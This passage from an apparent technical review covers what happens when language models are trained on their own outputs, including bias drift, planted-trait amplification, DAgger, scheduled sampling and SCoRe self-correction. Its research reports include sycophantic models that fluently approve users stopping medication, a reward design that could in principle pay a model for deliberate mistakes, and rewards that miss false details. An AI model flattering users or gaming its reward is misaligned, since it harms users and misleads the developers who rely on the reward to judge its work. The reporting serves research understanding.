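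Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *uniformly faithful* with error $\delta$ if the bias of the trained model differs from that of its training data by at most $\delta$ on average, whatever the data is. In each round, people add $m$ new examples and the model adds $k$. The bias then never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

To see where this comes from, suppose that the model always exaggerates the data's bias $b$ by the full $\delta$. The dataset stops changing when the new examples are as biased as the old ones:

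$$b = \frac{k}{m+k}(b + \delta), \qquad \text{so} \quad b = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta.$$

The model adds another $\delta$, which gives the formula above. This is the limit $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$ from the drift model, with $\lambda$ equal to the model's share of the new examples. The limit is $2\delta$ if the model supplies half of them and $5\delta$ if it supplies 80%, but there is no limit if it supplies all of them.

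In tests with 80% model-labeled data, the outcome depended strongly on $\delta$. An image classifier with a small $\delta$ increased its share of "dog" predictions by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, while its accuracy rose by 1.6 points because it had more data. Another model labeled the gender of people in photographs of activities such as cooking, where 70% of the people were women. It labeled 90% of them as women at the start and 97% after 16 rounds.

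Taori and Hashimoto also fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences, with the model again supplying 80% of the new data. One version sampled words at random, leaving out the most unlikely ones. The other used *beam search*, which looks for a continuation with a high overall probability. The average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, compared with 0.1 in human completions. Beam search also made the text less toxic, so the bias didn't always become more harmful.

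Training the model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorized its examples, made beam search much more stable. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text was less coherent and copied more of the training data.

Shumailov and colleagues generated their Wikipedia text with beam search too, which probably made their models collapse faster than random sampling would have. The results at temperature 0.3 in the TinyStories table fit this explanation, because a low temperature also favors likely words. In the translation chains described earlier, a low temperature instead preserved the facts, because a translation chain only has to keep one text intact. Training data has to cover the whole range of what the next model might write.

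### Which data shifts most

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested whether the original human text also matters. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a fresh model with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 4,000 posts drawn from a growing pool. They then added a mixture of posts it generated and new human posts to the pool. With tweets, quality and variety barely changed when the model wrote one sixteenth of the new posts. They fell more as its share rose to a half, and then leveled off.

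To find out which properties of the text mattered, the researchers divided tweets, Wikipedia paragraphs and two collections of Reddit posts into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each. Chains usually lost more when the human texts had varied wording. They lost less when the texts were of higher quality or, in several comparisons, covered a wider range of meanings. These are correlations, so they don't prove that changing a dataset's wording would change the result. The quality ratings also came from a language model.

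When the training data mixed Reddit, Twitter and Wikipedia, the properties of each source mostly affected only the text the model wrote in that source's style. Three of the 21 significant effects crossed from one source to another. A model's Reddit posts could therefore get worse while its encyclopedia articles stay much the same.

Political bias grew in some cases and weakened or reversed in others. Kovač and colleagues trained chains of models on tweets by US senators, with different mixtures of left-wing and right-wing posts. Strong bias in either direction weakened as neutral tweets replaced extreme ones. Moderate left-wing bias grew, while moderate right-wing bias became left-wing.

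### Planting a trait and watching it

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this question most directly in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They planted seven traits in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment, for which they used reckless financial advice. In one sycophantic example, the response calls a user's decision to replace all their books with rocks a stroke of genius.

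Roe and colleagues had the seeded model answer ordinary requests for advice, then trained a fresh copy of the initial model on its answers. That copy answered more requests for the next cycle, so the trait could pass between cycles only through the text. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 in answers to 12 test questions. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

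In supervised fine-tuning on a model's own chat answers, traits mostly faded or held steady, and whether they grew depended on small details of the setup. In Qwen3-4B, superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. With larger samples of 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss trait stayed near its original level, and in another test it lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

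When selected settings were repeated with new random seeds, the trait grew in 43 of 170 runs that reused the original seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 that trained a new one. The second figure is so low partly because the trait was hard to train into a new model. For hopelessness, two extra seed examples could turn almost no trait into a strong one, so many new seeded models had little of it to amplify. With the original seeded model, hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 runs, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

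The second method imitated pretraining by having models write free-form documents instead of chat answers. The trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. In the clearest cases, it grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50. As in the example with ten heights, small samples may matter because one unusually intense batch can shift the next model a long way.

The theory of next-token training described earlier would predict little change with larger samples. Training on a large, unselected sample from the old model pushes the new model to match the old one, not exceed it, and imperfect copying can weaken the trait.

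### When preferences push in one direction

The third method was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. Roe and colleagues always labeled the latest model's answer as chosen and the initial model's as rejected. This imitates a company that keeps updating a model for users who always prefer the newest version.

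When each cycle continued from the previous model, superstitious optimism and bliss grew strongly across a wide range of settings, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, growth mostly disappeared. The exception was training with a constant learning rate on a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

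As a simplification, suppose each round of training moves a model 5 points in the same direction. Ten consecutive rounds move it 50 points, while ten rounds that each restart from the initial model leave it only 5 points away. DPO penalizes moving too far, but Roe and colleagues measured the distance from the start of each cycle, so the penalty limited each step but not the total.

Without preference pairs, continuing from the previous model made little difference to hopelessness in the chat experiments, and training one model continuously on its own documents produced no significant growth. Combining the two matters because each preference pair trains the model to become less like the initial model, and continued training keeps what it has already learned.

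When a quirk grew, the model usually became less useful. One superstitious model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. A developer would easily notice such failures. But some sycophantic models stayed fluent while approving of users who stopped taking their medication. The models trained with DPO also often kept high coherence scores, although their sentences became much shorter.

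These experiments were small, with at most about a thousand examples per cycle and a single judge. They still contradict the claim that training a model on its own outputs always magnifies its quirks.

Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs can even improve its performance. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on its own programs without checking whether they worked. The share of test problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. They had adjusted the temperature and excluded unlikely tokens when sampling the programs, so the training text differed from the model's usual output. Training on text sampled this way also moves a model towards its most likely answers, which presumably helps with code because an unlikely token there is often a mistake.

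Selecting which outputs to train on can help or harm a model, depending on what the selection favors. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that models improved in math, science and coding by training on solutions they had checked themselves, but warns that this can reinforce systematic mistakes and the checker's preferences.

User feedback is a more worrying form of selection, because people may consistently prefer agreeable answers. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. As a similar precaution, the book summarizer's developers restarted each round of reinforcement learning from a supervised model. But after a restart, the model also loses any useful skills from earlier rounds that the new training data doesn't teach again.

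## Does training on the model's own current outputs close the gap?

In the fine-tuning loops above, the model's text was the target. To prepare a model for reading its own text, developers can use that text as the input and get the target from a better source. They need fresh text from the current model and a person or program that can determine what should follow it, even when the text contains mistakes.

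### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, works this way. In their kart-racing game, it proceeds as follows:

1. A human expert drives. The program records each game image with the expert's steering, and a first model learns to imitate it.
2. The model drives, and the program records the images it encounters, including ones from just before it falls off the track.
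3. The expert says how they would have steered in each of those images.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new model on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the researchers keep the model that does best on a separate test.

The expert can also take control some of the time in early rounds, so that a bad model doesn't fill the data with useless situations.

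With plain imitation, the extra loss can grow like $\varepsilon T^2$. DAgger's better guarantee comes from testing every model in situations that the model itself caused. Under certain mathematical conditions, retraining on all the data so far brings the average error over many rounds close to $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best single model for the whole collection. At least one model must do as well as the average, so that model has an error of about $\varepsilon_N$ in its own situations. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, its total loss satisfies

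$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $u$ is again the most that one wrong action can cost. However, $\varepsilon_N$ may be larger than $\varepsilon$, because the model also has to learn what to do in situations that the expert avoids. The conditions also don't strictly hold for neural networks.

In the kart game, more laps by the expert didn't help plain imitation, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because its expert always jumped well before reaching them. Models trained with DAgger got stuck during training and learned to get free. On handwritten words, where the model used its guess for one letter to help it read the next, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6%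 to 85.5%. The model could see an image of every letter, so a wrong guess did limited damage.

DAgger demands a lot from the expert, who has to give the right action in situations no expert would get into. The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. For a summarizer, someone would have to write a good continuation for every flawed summary.

A recent robotics experiment shows a limit of this approach. Robots often carry out several planned actions before checking the camera again, and a common explanation for why this helps is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, using a simulated robot that had to screw a leg into a table while seeing only the last two camera frames. Over three rounds, they added 120 corrections to 200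 demonstrations using HG-DAgger, a DAgger variant in which the expert takes over when a run goes wrong.

The corrections raised success, mainly by reducing simple failures such as missed insertions. But the best number of actions for the robot to take between looks hardly changed, so compounding errors explained less of the benefit than expected. The demonstrator's behavior mattered more. When it depended on something outside the two frames the model saw, such as how long the demonstrator had already paused, robots kept lining up the leg without picking it up. The corrections didn't fix this because they also depended on history that the robot couldn't see. Letting the model see more frames did help. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best models given more frames succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame model. The test covered only one task, and compounding errors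 mattered more when there were only 100 demonstrations.

### Mixing the model's words into its training text

Exposure bias is the same mismatch within a single sentence. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) tried to reduce it by replacing some of the correct earlier words in training with the model's own. Before each prediction, the training program randomly chooses whether the model reads the correct previous word or one it has just produced. At first it nearly always chooses the correct word, because an untrained model's words are random, but it chooses the model's own words more often as training continues.

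In photo captioning, replacing some of the real words in the training input with the model's own raised BLEU-4, a score for overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6, and the method contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 competition. A model that read only its own words throughout training scored just 11.2. Using random words as the replacements gave 29.2, so some of the benefit came from getting the model used to errors of any kind.

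The weakness of scheduled sampling is that its targets don't adjust to what the model has written. Suppose the training sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The next target is still the fifth word of the original, "walk". *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) points out that the model then learns to write "walk" a second time. A DAgger expert would read the model's words and end the sentence.

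Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that this problem remains even with unlimited data. Suppose half the training sentences are "I took a long walk" and half are "I took a deep breath". The program always replaces the fourth word with the model's own choice, which is equally likely to be "long" or "deep". The choice doesn't depend on the original sentence, but the target still comes from it, so after "deep" the target is "walk" half the time. A model that learned this perfectly would write "deep walk" or "long breath" in half its sentences. If the program replaced the word half the time, a quarter of the sentences would still be wrong. Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling did well in practice because training stopped before it reached this solution.

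Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model for the whole sentence, so training didn't require a correct word at every position. They began with a normally trained model and gradually let it write more of each sentence. This worked better than scheduled sampling on summarization, translation and captioning.

### Practice at correcting fresh mistakes

A model that revises its own drafts also needs to practice on its own mistakes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on stored corrections to math answers. Some of these were the model's own successful revisions, and others paired a wrong answer with a separate right one. The researchers then developed SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning on fresh attempts. The last two columns give shares of all problems:

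| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong and right answers paired | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

During training on the paired answers, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of drafts from the original model but worse at correcting its own new drafts. This is unusually direct evidence of harm from distribution shift, because only the source of the drafts differed. The new mistakes could also have been harder to fix, but this probably isn't the main reason, because first-attempt accuracy had hardly changed. Similarly, in code, training on pairs raised a Gemini model's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but revising its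 own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

Using fresh drafts removes this mismatch, but ordinary reinforcement learning still failed to teach correction. The model could earn just as much by giving its best answer first and then leaving it alone, and it learned to do that. SCoRe therefore has two stages:

1. Training rewards only the second attempt, and a penalty keeps first attempts close to the original model's. The model can then earn more only by revising better.
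2. Training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Fixing an answer earns $\alpha$, and spoiling one costs $\alpha$.

Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1. The total reward for a wrong answer followed by a right one is then $1 + \alpha$, which is more than the 2 for two right answers, so a model could in principle increase its reward by making mistakes on purpose. There is little sign that this happened. First-attempt accuracy improved in math and fell only from 53.7% to 52.4% in code, where second-attempt accuracy reached 64.6%.

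Both additions contributed to the gain from revising in math, which was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. But much of SCoRe's final accuracy came from better first attempts. A model trained only to give single answers got 61.8% right on its first attempt, just 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempt. Revising also helped when the number of answers was fixed at 32 per problem. A vote among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote that used half of the 32 answers for revisions raised it by 10.5. The model trained on only one round of revision, so these results don't show whether longer chains of revisions would stay stable.

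### A teacher that reads the student's text

SCoRe needs correct answers during training. If nobody has them, a stronger model can supply the targets. Ordinary distillation trains a student model to imitate text that a teacher model wrote. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The targets therefore fit what the student wrote. For example, if the student has written "I took a walk", the teacher can favor a full stop next.

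*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) includes an experiment in which the teacher and the student were the same small model, FLAN-T5 Large, but only the teacher had trained on grade-school math problems. Before distillation, the teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems and the student 14.4%. After distillation, students did better than the teacher, and those trained entirely on their own text did best. This is encouraging, but it is one result with an old, weak model.

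The teacher now has to process unfamiliar text, and it may give poor feedback on a half-finished solution containing a mistake the teacher would never have made. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) addresses this by training the teacher with reinforcement learning on situations the student creates. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines where on-policy distillation helps and where it does harm.

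### Agents that practice with summaries

Agents trained on complete histories may also do badly when they have to continue from a summary. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains web-search agents to do this. When the agent's 32,000-token context is nearly full, a separate model summarizes the history, so the agent reads a summary of its own work that it didn't write. In training, every segment of a run gets the same credit, based on whether the final answer was right.

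The table shows the average share of questions answered correctly by three agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters:

| Training and use | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, no summaries | 34.1% | 15.1% | 7.3% |
| No extra training, with summaries | 41.0% | 18.3% | 10.6% |
| Trained without summaries, then used them | 41.4% | 24.0% | 10.7% |
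| Trained with summaries | 42.9% | 27.0% | 13.3% |

Training with summaries raised the agents' scores by an average of 4.4 points over using summaries without training. Training without summaries added 2.0, so a little over half of the gain came from including them in training. Even that part may not come only from familiarity with summaries, because they also let training runs continue past the context limit, so the agents could learn from longer searches. Summary quality also mattered. For the smallest agent, fine-tuning the summarizer added 5.7 points, while training the agent to use the summaries added 3.9.

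Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, had the agent write its own summaries. It opens a branch for a subtask, such as finding the faulty file, and returns a short message when it finishes. The software then removes the steps in between. Besides rewarding success, the full training method penalizes the agent for filling its main context, straying from a subtask or making failed tool calls. The researchers tested a 36-billion-parameter model on research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) and software problems (SWE-bench):

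| Agent | Research, untrained | Research, trained | Software, untrained | Software, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, up to 327,000 tokens | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| 32,000 tokens, no summaries | 28.6% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| 32,000 tokens, summary when full | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| 32,000 tokens, folding, ordinary training | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| 32,000 tokens, folding, full method | 42.0% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

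Before training, the agent with ordinary summaries was 9.2 and 6.4 points behind the one with its full history, and after training it was 1.3 and 2.4 points behind. Training closed most of the gap, but the agent may have learned to write better summaries as well as to read them, and to use a small context more carefully. On the research questions, the agent with a small context and no summaries gained even more, 16 points.

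### What practice can't fix

The text a model generates for its own training starts to go out of date as soon as training changes the model. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can make training collapse. A poor summary of the model's history leads to failure, learning from that failure makes the model worse, and its next summaries are poorer still. Standard methods can correct for changes in how likely the model is to take an action, but not for changes in the summaries it reads before acting. Shao and colleagues therefore also train the model to act on a summary much as it would on the full history. This raised one question-answering score from 34.9 to 38.5 but lowered another from 33.3 to 32.9.

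Producing fresh text for every update takes a lot of compute, so developers often use text from a slightly earlier version of the model. The Context-Folding team allowed text from up to five updates earlier. Training with ReSum took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, partly because its runs were longer. For the 2021 book summarizer, generating new input for a single summary at the top of the tree would have taken over 200 calls to the model, which helps explain why the team trained in stages and prepared the lower levels in advance.

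Training on a model's own outputs also can't restore information that a summary left out. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) derives a minimum error rate for any kind of compressed memory, however the model was trained. For example, specifying one of about a million equally likely codes takes 20 bits, so a model whose memory holds only 9 bits will be wrong at least half the time. Training can teach the model to choose better what to keep, or to look up what is missing if the original is still available.

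Finally, better inputs don't help if the judge can't see the error. A labeler who reads only the summary with the burned letter, for example, can't tell that it is wrong. Automatic rewards can have a similar weakness. Shao and colleagues give a small reward to summaries used in successful runs, so a summary with a false detail can still earn it if the detail doesn't affect the answer. A reward for the final answer does penalize errors that change the answer, even if nobody can tell where they began, but it requires questions with known answers. For a new novel, someone who had read the book would have to write those questions and answers.
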